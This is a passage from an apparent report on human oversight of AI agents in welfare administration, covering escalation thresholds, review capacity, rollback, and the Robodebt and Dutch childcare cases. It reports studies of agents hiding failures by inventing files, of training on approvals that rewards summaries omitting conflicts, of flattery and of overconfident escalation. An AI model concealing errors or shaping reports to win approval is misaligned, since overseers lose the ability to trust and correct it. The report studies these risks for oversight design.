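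Checking a claim takes little effort when it rests on a record that the agent can cite. If the award states a rent of £560 and links to the right page of the tenancy agreement, the officer can see in a few seconds that the agreed rent is £650. Ordinary software can also repeat the calculation. The officer still has to open the page, and the agent may have cited the wrong document, for example an old agreement when the tenant signed a new one in March.

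Finding out what the agent left out takes much more work than checking what it wrote. An officer can verify every sentence in a refusal and still not know that the file contains a hospital letter explaining why the claim was late. Relins and Birks point out that an AI's analysis can mislead even if every statement in it is true. To confirm that the agent left out nothing important, the officer has to look through the file, as she would have done without the agent.

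Software can reduce this effort. It could list every document in the file and mark those the agent never opened, so that the hospital letter would stand out. The software must compile the list from its own record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account. Hossain and colleagues' system does this and reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. But such a list cannot show that the agent opened the letter and ignored it, or that it never requested a letter it should have known it needed. An officer would need experience of similar claims to notice either.

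Their argument is therefore strongest for work that is mainly deciding what matters in a long and untidy file, such as a police intelligence summary or a complicated care assessment. It is weaker for a routine housing claim that depends on a rent, a wage and an address. Even then, an easy check may test the wrong thing. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written programs that passed their automated tests were often unfit for use.

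### Training an agent on approvals

A supplier that trains the model on officers' decisions rewards the model for awards they approved and penalises it for awards they rejected. The model therefore gets the same reward for an error that officers miss as for a correct award.

Suppose 100 claims each contain two conflicting documents, and the agent gets 20 of the claims wrong. If its summaries mention the conflict, officers look more closely, catch 15 of the errors and approve the other 85 awards. If its summaries leave the conflict out, officers catch only two errors and approve 98 awards. Training on approvals strengthens whatever tends to come before an approval, so it would reward the second kind of summary, although that kind lets 18 wrong awards through instead of 5.

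Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve fluent explanations without much scrutiny, and training on those approvals produces more confident summaries and simpler plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer is then less likely to look closely, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the work was right.

Mitchell and colleagues did not measure such a loop, but they and others cite research that makes parts of their argument plausible. In one study, AI models validated users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted the more flattering models. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which changes to training or instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Other research has found agents concealing a failure by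 inventing a file or substituting a source. None of these studies involved an agent trained on benefits officers' approvals, so they cannot show whether its summaries would get worse, or how quickly.

The same thing can happen without training the model. If the housing office's manager judges the staff who configure the agent by its approval rate, those staff may keep rewording its instructions until officers stop objecting. Some changes will fix real mistakes, but others, such as an instruction to keep summaries short, may remove the sentence that used to prompt an officer to open the file.

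Mitchell and colleagues say that approvals should guide training only if someone audits them against independent measures of how good the oversight is. The housing office could use the blind decisions described earlier. At 20 a week, these would provide only about a thousand examples a year, whereas the officers' approvals would provide a hundred thousand, so a supplier looking for training data will be tempted to use the approvals.

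## Escalation and who decides which cases reach a person

Escalation means passing a case from the system to a person, or from one person to another with more authority. Escalating only some cases leaves time to review them carefully. If the housing office's officers review only 40 of the day's 400 claims, they have 42 minutes for each, enough to read the tenancy agreement and phone the tenant. But whoever chooses the 40 claims also decides which mistakes the officers have a chance to correct.

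### Six ways a claim can reach an officer

| Trigger | Example in the housing office | Who controls it | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Every refusal goes to an officer | Lawmakers, or the manager who writes the rule | Errors in claims that the rule treats as safe |
| Confidence threshold | Every claim on which the agent's confidence is below 95% goes to an officer | Whoever sets the threshold, and the supplier whose model produces the confidence score | Errors that come with high confidence |
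| The agent's request | The agent asks which of two tenancy agreements applies | The supplier that trained the model, and the staff who write its instructions | Errors where the agent guesses instead of asking |
| Random sampling | An officer checks 18 claims a day, whatever they contain | The manager who sets the sample size | Most errors of every type, because the sample is small |
| An official's choice | An officer opens a claim because she recognises the landlord's name | The officer, if the software lets her search claims before notices go out | Errors in claims that look ordinary |
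| The applicant's request | A tenant asks for a person to look again | The tenant, and the staff who write the notice and design the request form | Errors that tenants don't notice, errors in their favour, and errors affecting people who give up |

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses rules to sort applications. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that sends "complex" applications straight to an officer and automatically approves the eligibility of "routine" ones. An officer then makes the final decision on routine applications and can overturn the tool's approval. IRCC says the rules for one such tool come from officers or from machine learning on earlier files. For temporary resident visas, IRCC (2022) promised that only an officer could refuse an application and that the system would never recommend refusal.

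A benefits office could copy the Canadian promise, which would protect tenants from refusals that no person has seen. But it would not help the tenant whose rent the agent misread, because her award counts as an approval even though it is £90 too low, and approvals would not have to go to a person.

German tax law guards against this kind of blind spot with random sampling. Tax office staff normally check only the points that software flags, according to Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a German state's audit office. Since 2016 the law has required the software to also pick enough returns at random for a full examination. Staff must look beyond the flags in these returns, so they can find errors that the software missed.

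The people who design a system also control how often it offers to connect users to a person. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a redesigned commercial assistant with about 2,700 users. The redesign reduced the share of responses that offered a handover from 9.56% to 2.49%. Handovers themselves hardly changed, at 8.56% before and 8.20% after, so the users who wanted a person apparently still found one. A tenant who doesn't know she can ask for an officer may depend more on the offer.

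### When a system should pass a case on

Computer scientists study confidence thresholds under the names selective prediction and learning to defer. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough. A stricter threshold makes its answers more accurate but leaves more cases for someone else. In learning to defer, the system also takes into account how well that person would do, and keeps a case only if its own expected loss is lower than the person's.

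DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for a simple case in which the person is always right. Let *p* be the probability that the agent's decision is correct, *W* the cost of a wrong decision and *L* the cost of a person's time. If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it escalates, the cost is *L*. It should therefore escalate when

(1 − *p*)*W* > *L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

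Suppose a review costs the housing office £15 and a wrong award does £300 of harm. The threshold is then 1 − 15/300, or 95%. If the agent has a 92% chance of being right, the expected harm is £24, so a review is worth paying for. If it has a 98% chance, the expected harm is £6, and the agent should go ahead without one.

Officers make mistakes too, so they don't always help most on the claims that are hardest for the agent. If an officer has probability *q* of getting the claim right, escalation costs *L* + (1 − *q*)*W*. For simple claims, which officers get right 98% of the time, this cost is £21 and the threshold falls to 93%. For disputed late claims, which they get right only 80% of the time, the cost is £75 and the threshold falls to 75%. The rule would then leave a late claim with an agent that had a 78% chance of being right.

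Someone also has to put a monetary value on the harm from a wrong decision, which is a policy choice. If a wrongful refusal could cost a tenant her home, the office might value the harm at £3,000 instead of £300, and the threshold for refusals would rise to 99.5%. Lawmakers could reasonably debate that figure, but it may be in a settings file that only the staff who configure the agent open.

The rule fails if the agent's confidence estimates are inaccurate. An agent that reports 97% confidence when its real chance of being right is 92% will decide a claim that it should have escalated to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Judging by how readily they escalated, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

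The models also differed greatly in how accurate they were at the point where they were as likely to act as to escalate. That point was about 53% accuracy for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with the other could therefore sharply raise or lower the number of cases an office's agent escalates, even if its instructions stay the same.

Telling a model about the costs helped only under some conditions. One small model chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Telling it that a mistake cost four times as much as escalation raised this to only 64%, but also giving it extra time to reason raised it to 79%. After training on worked examples, the same model got almost every choice right. In all these tests, the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, a figure that real claims don't come with. Without it, the trained model was right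 about 84% of the time.

The rule also fails if there are too few officers. Suppose 90 claims a day fall below the 95% threshold but the officers have time for 40. The backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 1,000 claims, or 25 days' work, after four weeks. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the cost of escalating a case should include the delay it causes for others. If one more claim in the queue causes £9 of delay, escalation costs £24 instead of £15, and the threshold drops from 95% to 92%.

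The best threshold therefore changes with the backlog. This uses officers' time efficiently, but a claim might reach a person on a quiet Tuesday while an identical one might not after a bank holiday, and a benefits office would find this hard to justify to the tenant whose claim wasn't seen by a person.

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research on learning to defer still assumes one model and one person, with a rule learned in advance from past data. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) is more realistic in one respect, because it lets a person's accuracy change with the number of cases she has already handled. It also sets a maximum and a minimum workload for her. In a benefits office, a minimum could also keep officers in practice.

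### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent can also ask for help in the middle of a task. Chat assistants used to do this rarely. On *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), they scored 24.2% on average for asking clarifying questions. Twelve of the older models scored under 10%, while the newest models at the time scored between 62% and 81%. Suppliers control at least some of this behaviour through training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous.

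The test closest to benefits work gave much worse results. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance, 56% of which left out a fact that an adjudicator would need to decide the case. Four AI systems, all with access to the law and the official guidance, recognised that something was missing in an average of 15% of these cases. GPT 5.2 did best, at 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 8% and wrongly declared the claimant ineligible in 68%, although none of the incomplete cases contained a disqualifying fact.

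Instructing GPT 5.2 to hold back when facts were missing raised its score on incomplete cases from 30% to 90%. But its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%, because it became more likely to hold back on claims that were ready to decide. An office that relied on such instructions could fill its officers' queue with claims that did not need a person's review.

Afane and colleagues did better by splitting the work into stages. One AI agent lists everything the law requires, a second marks which items the facts in the file satisfy, and a third checks the second's work. The system decides the case only if no important item is missing, and otherwise reports what is missing. It was right in 89% of both complete and incomplete cases. However, the researchers made the incomplete cases by deleting facts, while real files more often contain conflicting or ambiguous evidence. A checklist would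 not have caught the misread rent either.

Agents that work through many steps have similar trouble. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), human annotators put three to five information gaps into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. The agents passed 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information at the start, and 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask a simulated colleague.

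Passing a task required resolving every gap, so even an agent that spotted each gap 80% of the time would resolve all four in only 41% of tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%. Just over half of the agents' questions were relevant, so a busy colleague would also have spent time on irrelevant ones. Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved at both kinds of task even when trained on only one.

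Sometimes an agent keeps working even though it has enough evidence that it needs help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave programming agents tasks with obstacles, some of which only an outsider could remove, such as a folder the agents had no permission to change. In those cases, the agents had found enough evidence of the problem in 98.6% of runs, but 34.0% of runs continued until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps. Adding a tool for escalating to a person cut this to 6.7%, though one model rarely used it.

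The housing office could apply this with little effort by giving its agent an explicit way to stop and pass a claim to a person, for example when the earnings database is down. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but an office should run its own tests with the kinds of incomplete claims it receives.

### A day with 20 wrong decisions

Suppose the agent gets 20 of the day's 400 claims wrong. It escalates 40 claims, which contain 12 of the errors, so nobody sees the other 8. The officers catch 70% of the 12, which means that on average they correct 8.4 errors and approve 3.6.

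The agent has chosen well in this example. Forty claims picked at random would contain only two errors on average, of which the officers would catch 1.4. If the officers instead spread their time over all 400 claims, at 4.2 minutes each, they would have to catch 42% of all errors to match escalation. But the escalated claims contain only 12 of the 20 errors, so even perfect officers could not correct more than 12 unless someone changed which claims the agent escalates.

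Suppose the officers also check a random 18 of the 360 claims that the agent kept. Those 360 contain eight errors, so even if the officers recognise every error they see, they will find on average 18 × 8/360, or 0.4, errors a day, which is one every two and a half days. Random checks are therefore a very poor way of correcting mistakes.

These checks let the office estimate how many mistakes nobody sees. Over 20 working days, the officers would check 360 claims and find about eight errors. The office could then estimate that the agent makes errors on about 2% of the claims it keeps, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4%, or between 4 and 16 unseen errors a day. The estimate is imprecise, but the log of escalated claims contains no information about these errors. If an update to the model tripled the error rate, the officers would find about 24 errors a month instead of about 8, and the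 manager would have good reason to investigate.

The checks raise the officers' load from 40 claims a day to 58 and cut the time for each from 42 minutes to 29, so the officers may catch fewer of the errors in the escalated claims. The office might do 18 checks a day for a month after each update and fewer at other times.

### What an officer can do with an escalated claim

As with any override, the officer needs the authority to enter a different award herself. Reviewers in Australia's planned route for exceptional aged care cases will likewise have real power only if they can depart from the algorithm's classification.

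If the tenant receives nothing while her claim waits, each day in the queue hurts her, and the officer has a reason to approve the agent's figure quickly. If the software issues the agent's award after five days without a reply, a backlog longer than that means every escalated claim is approved without review. The office could instead pay the undisputed part at once, so that the tenant with the misread rent would be £90 short for a few days rather than without any help.

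Forty-two minutes is enough for most claims if the manager lets officers use all of it. An officer who also answers the phones, or whose manager counts completed claims, may spend only ten minutes on each one.

She also needs the original documents, because an agent's handover note can leave out information she needs. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' notes almost always named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. In the housing office, the agent might write that the rent is unclear without mentioning that it emailed the tenant about it yesterday. The officer also can't rely on the agent to pick out the relevant papers. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which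 case notes concerned a family's goals, especially in complex cases.

Some claims should go on to a second person. Afane and colleagues retell the story of a California unemployment claims processor who kept passing questions to senior colleagues. "I've only been here 17 years," he said, explaining that the people who really understood the system had been there for 25 or more. A second reviewer can also catch errors that the first one missed. If she independently caught 70% of the 3.6 errors that the officers approved each day, she would correct about 2.5 more. But if the same four officers did both reviews of all 40 claims, they would have 21 minutes for each review. If the second reviewer received only the claims on which the officer disagreed with the agent, she would never see those 3.6 errors, because the officer had agreed with the agent on those claims.

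Finally, the officers' findings have to reach whoever sets the threshold. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system gets no feedback on the cases it doesn't escalate. If early results overstate its accuracy on some type of case, it will stop escalating that type and lose the evidence that would have corrected the estimate. Their method starts from a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy and escalates more until experts have reviewed enough cases. They tested it on mathematics and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts were always right, so it would need adapting for a benefits office.

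Random checks also address this problem, because people review some of the claims that the agent did not escalate. IRCC says it routinely compares its tool's results with applications that received a full human review. A similar comparison would be of little use to the housing office if only the supplier could change the threshold and the contract did not require the supplier to act on the results.

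### When applications surge

All these arrangements depend on officers having time, and AI is making it easier for the public to send them work. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, in which the public's use of AI had led to more requests or more complicated ones. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them. In the others, only outside sources such as news outlets did.

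Schmitz and colleagues found longer or more complex requests in 76 cases and extra requests in 50, with both in 42. Some letters to Germany's social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Nine cases concerned benefits and social protection. Despite the word "agentic", almost all the cases involved people using a language model to write text and then submitting it themselves.

The study can't show how common such surges are or how much of any surge AI caused. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive examples, had figures on volume for just 25 of them, and note that some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. They describe the effects so far as moderate.

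Other institutions report similar pressure. Australia's workplace tribunal estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years, partly because of longer claims written with AI (The Next Web, *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*). Applications to 12 research funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025 (Times Higher Education, *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, 2026). *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once reviewers persistently receive more material than they can handle.

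If the housing office's claims rose from 400 to 600 a day and the agent still escalated 10%, the officers would have 28 minutes for each escalated claim instead of 42. If they still took 42 minutes, the backlog would grow by 20 claims a day. The manager could lower the threshold so that only 40 claims reached them, but the agent would then decide 560 claims alone instead of 360. Longer applications would make matters worse because each would take an officer more time to read.

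Requests from tenants could use up the officers' time even if the number of claims stayed the same. Suppose the agent refuses 80 claims a day and five of those tenants currently ask for a person to look again. If AI assistants made asking so easy that 40 did, their requests would fill the officers' day, leaving no time to review the claims the agent had escalated. But some of the extra requests would come from tenants whom the agent had wrongly refused and who would previously have given up, so the increase would also reveal errors that had gone unnoticed.

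Governments had responded explicitly to AI in just over half of the 84 cases. In 21 they introduced AI tools of their own, in 13 they made small changes to the service, and in 14 they made requests harder to submit. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to work and to be the quickest option, but warn that they deter poorer and less digitally confident people most. In many places, charging a fee to apply for welfare would also be illegal. Extra steps would not shorten the letters that still arrived. If the housing office added such steps to requests for review, it would weaken the only escalation trigger that a tenant can use herself.

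## Correcting decisions afterwards and changing the system itself

A tenant can challenge a wrong award after the office has paid it, but a successful challenge usually helps only one person. A manager can change the agent so that it stops making the same mistake. This affects every later claim but doesn't help tenants who already have a wrong decision, unless someone goes back and finds them.

### Who can reopen a decision

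Review bodies differ between countries, but their powers usually look something like this:

| Reviewer | What they can do for one tenant | What they can do for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Another official in the same agency | Correct the award, within the agency's own policy | Report the fault to the staff who configure the agent |
| A tribunal | Replace the decision with its own | Often nothing directly, because the agency may treat the ruling as being about one case |
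| A court | Strike down an unlawful decision | Rule that a whole method is unlawful |
| An ombudsman | Recommend an apology or compensation | Investigate the whole system and publish the findings, but not order a change |

Most reviews begin only when someone complains, so they depend partly on what the notice includes. If it states a rent of £560, the tenant can see at once that the agent has misread her agreement. If it gives only the final award, she has to work backwards through the calculation to find the error.

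Robodebt in Australia and the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands show how much harm an administrative process can do even when all these reviewers exist. Neither involved an AI agent.

### Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

The Robodebt scheme used a fixed calculation to recover overpaid benefits. The department took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. It issued a debt to anyone who could not explain a difference.

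Suppose a woman is out of work and on benefits for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no income, then earns $1,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging her $13,000 over the year gives $500 a fortnight, so the calculation wrongly shows $6,500 of undeclared income for the time she was on benefits.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

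In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging people's income might not comply with the law, which required officials to use actual fortnightly income. A briefing to two ministers in February 2015 noted that the law would need to change. But by 3 March, the proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet could have stopped the scheme at that point, but a minister who had read only the proposal would not have known there was a problem.

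On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, issued the first of five rulings explaining why Robodebt was unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The Canberra Times reports that a royal commission later counted 431 tribunal decisions against averaged debts (424 on the department's page) and 114 that accepted them. That is about one tribunal decision for every 800 people affected. More people may have asked the department to reconsider, but very few got an independent ruling. In a fifth of the cases, the tribunal accepted a method that the government later admitted had no proper legal basis.

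Each ruling against the department helped only the person who had appealed. The department did not take these cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the decisions would have become public, and it "felt free to reject the reasoning" in them. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of its appeals branch told the commission she had not read one key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. The staff had other work, but they could have shared the reading, at about 33 decisions per person a year, or fewer than one a week.

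The Ombudsman's involvement did not stop the scheme either. The Federal Court notes that, according to the commission, one of the Ombudsman's reports on the scheme resulted from deception involving the Department of Social Services.

The commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government carried out about 220,000 reviews of people's income before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Four in five reviews therefore came after the government had good reason to stop, though not every review led to a debt.

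In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A class action began the same month. The government response, written by the former opposition, says the scheme ended in mid-2020 because the Federal Court had found it unlawful. The judgment was public and addressed the method, so it was hard to treat as one person's case, unlike the tribunal's unpublished rulings.

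The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that, in a 2021 settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million and not to pursue certain people for invalid debts. The royal commission then uncovered documents about what officials had known, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026. The last payments may not arrive until July 2028, nearly nine years after the government gave up averaging.

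### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Software played a smaller part in the Dutch scandal. A self-learning model selected benefit applications for extra checks, but people decided how harshly to treat the parents. Under the tax authority's "all or nothing" approach, parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. For example, parents who had received €10,000 and paid €50 too little towards their childcare could owe the full €10,000.

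*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes many occasions when ministers or senior officials could have changed course.

| Date | Warning or ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Advisers at the Council of State recommend a clause allowing exceptions in cases of hardship | The cabinet leaves it out, in effect because the benefits office should operate like a machine |
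| 2009 | The State Advocate, a legal adviser to the government, says the authority could reclaim less and should assess each case individually | The authority chooses full repayment, which he had called "arguable" |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | Officials at the social affairs ministry oppose changing the law, and the idea lapses |
| 13 March 2017 | An internal adviser, Palmen, writes that the authority acted reprehensibly and recommends compensation | Managers discuss the process but not the content of her memo |
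| 9 August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families and recommends compensation | Ministers treat it as an isolated case |
| 23 October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandons its support for "all or nothing" | The government introduces proportionate repayments in December |
| 4 November 2019 | Members of parliament demand an end to debt recovery in related cases | The responsible minister suspends it for all benefits |

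For years, going to court made the problem worse. The authority had asked the courts to confirm its strict reading of the law, and the Council of State let it stand. In 2012 the responsible minister, Frans Weekers, wanted parents to pay only the missing contributions. After another ruling that December, his officials told him that full recovery was the only legal option. A law professor, Marseille, told the inquiry that the court had been misreading the childcare law and had "wilfully adopted a position of helplessness". A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

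The Council of State ruled for one of the 232 families on 8 March 2017, the same day as Carney's first ruling in Australia. It found that the authority had broken the rules when it stopped the family's payments. The family's lawyer expected a settlement, but the authority asked for more documents. In both countries, the harmful practice continued for another two years and eight months.

Internal review was little better. The authority left some parents' objections unanswered for two years, and the officials who handled objections were not independent of those who made the original decisions. Between 2012 and 2019 it also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent, which denied them an affordable repayment plan. When the government checked a random sample of these labels, it could not justify 94% of them by 2020 standards.

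Outside pressure finally changed the policy. Journalists from the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and several members of parliament kept asking questions. In August 2019 Menno Snel, then the responsible minister, learned that 8,405 parents were involved in similar cases and that 4,527 of them still had debts. Officials advised against suspending recovery for them, partly because this could look like an admission that things had gone wrong. They also said that reminders and enforcement orders would keep going out because it was "technically not possible to stop this". Snel followed their advice until November, and told the inquiry that it had taken pressure from parliament to change his mind.

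By then the damage was severe. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though this figure does not show how many would have been removed anyway. More than 68,000 people have come forward as victims, according to NL Times (2026).

### How long an appeal would take to expose an agent's mistake

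Suppose an update makes the housing office's agent wrongly refuse two late claims a day, and one in 20 of those tenants appeals. On average, the first appeal will arrive after ten working days. If the tribunal takes 12 weeks to decide it, the agent will have wrongly refused about 140 claims by then. If only one in 800 appealed, the office would wait about 400 working days, or more than a year and a half, for the first appeal.

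The tribunal might not recognise the pattern either. Robodebt used one formula, so anyone who understood why one averaged debt was wrong also understood what was wrong with the rest. The agent's reading of "good cause" is visible only across many decisions, so a tribunal that sees one strange refusal may reasonably take it for a single bad judgement.

The agency can limit the harm while people wait for a dispute to be resolved. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials not start or continue recovering a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it. But an agency's software has to let officials hold off recovery, and the Dutch system for sending reminders did not.

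### Changing, rolling back or stopping the agent

People can correct an agent in the same places where they set its choices, such as its instructions and thresholds. The times in this table are assumptions about the fictional housing office, not measurements.

| Change | Who can make it | How soon it could take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send more claims to officers | The manager and the staff who configure the agent | The same day | Officers have less time for each claim |
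| Remove a permission, such as ordering payments | The office's IT staff | The same day | Officers have to do that step themselves |
| Rewrite an instruction | The staff who configure the agent, with the manager's approval | A few days, including tests on old claims | The new wording may cause new mistakes |
| Return to an earlier model version | The supplier, or the office if its contract allows | Hours, if the supplier still runs that version | The office loses any improvements in the newer version |
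| Suspend the agent | The manager or the supplier | Minutes | Officers have to decide every claim by hand |
| End the contract | The agency's leaders | Months | The agency needs a new system or more staff |

An agency can suspend an agent quickly but may not have enough staff to take over its work. If an officer needs 20 minutes to decide a claim from scratch, the four officers can handle 84 of the 400 that arrive each day. The backlog would grow by 316 a day, or 1,580 in a five-day week. If the agent had been getting 20 claims a day wrong, suspending it for that week would prevent at most 100 wrong decisions and delay 1,580 others. Unless the mistakes were very serious, a manager might sensibly leave the agent running. An agency that has cut its staff to the number an agent requires may therefore be unable to use its formal power to switch the agent off.

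Stopping the agent for one type of claim is much easier. The 20 late claims that arrive each day would take officers 6 hours and 40 minutes, less than one officer's working day. Deciding all 80 of the day's refusals themselves would take officers nearly 27 of the 28 hours available. Either way, they would need recent practice in deciding claims and their own access to the earnings database, not just to what the agent found there.

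Partial suspension also requires the office to know which claims the fault affects. In August 2019 the Dutch authority could not tell which parents in the similar cases had lost their benefits unlawfully, and Snel gave this as a reason for not suspending recovery for all of them.

Rolling back an update does not correct past decisions either. Suppose an update led the agent to refuse two more late claims a day, and the office noticed after 60 working days. The earlier model would treat new claims as before, but about 120 tenants would still have a refusal they might not otherwise have received. To find them, the office needs a record of which model version and instructions the agent used for each claim. It could then run the claims decided after the update through the earlier version and send any that came out differently to an officer. It should not just adopt the earlier model's answers,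 because that model made mistakes too.

The office may not be able to correct past decisions or change the system without the supplier. If the contract lets the supplier replace a model without notice and delete the old version, the manager can't return to that version or find out what it would have decided. The agency has to negotiate notice of changes and access to old versions before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier.

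### Approval before launch and control afterwards

In many agencies, the people with the most power over a software project use that power before the software goes into operation. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* reports interviews conducted in 2025 with six German officials, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipality. The officials described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could veto a project.

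These units usually became involved at particular moments, such as when a project began, moved from a trial to an internal prototype, started using a new kind of data or gained a new feature. The officials did not generally see oversight as a continuing task. Only one knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority specifically over AI.

The vetoes influenced projects even when nobody used them. Some officials said their teams had reduced the scope of a project before showing it to the compliance units, which may have removed useful features as well as risky ones. Relations between project teams and compliance units were often adversarial, although officials who had worked in mixed teams of experts and project staff reported smoother approval and more successful projects.

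Six interviews can show that such arrangements exist and how they might fail, but not how common they are. Even if all six officials had described the same thing, and the researchers had picked their agencies at random, it could be true of as few as 54% of agencies. In fact, the researchers recruited all six through a course on AI in government that one of the team coordinated, so the officials probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. The interviews also did not test whether the compliance units' approvals had prevented any harm.

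The interviews point to a gap in the oversight of agents. A supplier's model update might not count as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature, so a compliance unit that had examined the housing office's agent in January might not be told when the agent's behaviour changed in June. The agency could close this gap by requiring a new check for each update and regularly giving the unit results from test claims. The unit would also need the authority to pause a running agent, since a veto over new projects would come too late.

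### Outcomes and design

Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that checking outcomes is the wrong place to look for accountability. By the time an official reviews a result, other people have already decided what the system should aim for, which data it uses and how to weigh competing goals. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for holding people accountable for visible outcomes while leaving this earlier delegation of authority untouched.

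Santoro imagines a city that uses one system to manage traffic, energy, policing and budgets. No single decision looks wrong, but over time investment moves towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Reviewing the decisions one at a time would not reveal this shift. Santoro wants governments to set limits in advance on what a system may optimise and when it must pause for a person, and to make suppliers show how they meet these limits before winning a contract.

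Robodebt supports much of this argument. The tribunal overturned hundreds of debts calculated by averaging income, while the department kept using the method. The Dutch courts also decided parents' cases one by one, under a law that lawmakers had passed without a hardship clause.

But individual cases in both countries also exposed the design fault. Carney explained what was wrong with averaging by examining one person's debt, and the Council of State abandoned "all or nothing" in rulings on just two cases. The Australian department could have learned from its tribunal defeats and chose not to. Controls at the design stage also failed when cabinet approved a proposal that concealed the legal problem.

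Santoro's city is hypothetical, and one of the essay's real examples fits its argument badly. In Allegheny County, staff decide which child welfare reports to investigate, and they declined to investigate about a third of the cases that the county's tool marked as mandatory. The essay nevertheless includes this tool among systems that "do not wait for episodic human approval".

There is still a good case for system-level control. If the housing office corrects its instruction on late claims, the change applies to about 5,000 claims a year and treats similar tenants alike, whichever officer is on duty. Individual overrides would correct only the claims that officers happened to examine. But a mistake in the new instruction would also affect all 5,000 claims.

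The people who write instructions cannot foresee every tenant's circumstances. If the instructions accept hospital stays as good cause, an agent may still reject a tenant who missed the deadline because she was caring for a dying parent at home. Similarly, applying "all or nothing" more consistently would not have helped the Dutch parents whose paperwork contained small mistakes.

An office therefore needs someone who can decide unusual cases, and a way to use those decisions to change the system when such cases turn out to be common. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies tell senior officials about important tribunal decisions, that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions, and that managers respond to feedback from frontline staff. The government accepted all the recommendations at least in principle. But in March 2026 Chaney (2026), an independent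 member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions.

The housing office could make the same connection by requiring the staff who configure the agent to search for similar claims after every successful appeal. If the tenant who cared for her parent wins, the staff would look for other refusals in which a tenant mentioned caring for a relative, and an officer would reopen them. In the earlier example, the first successful appeal could then help all 140 tenants instead of only the one who appealed.

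## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

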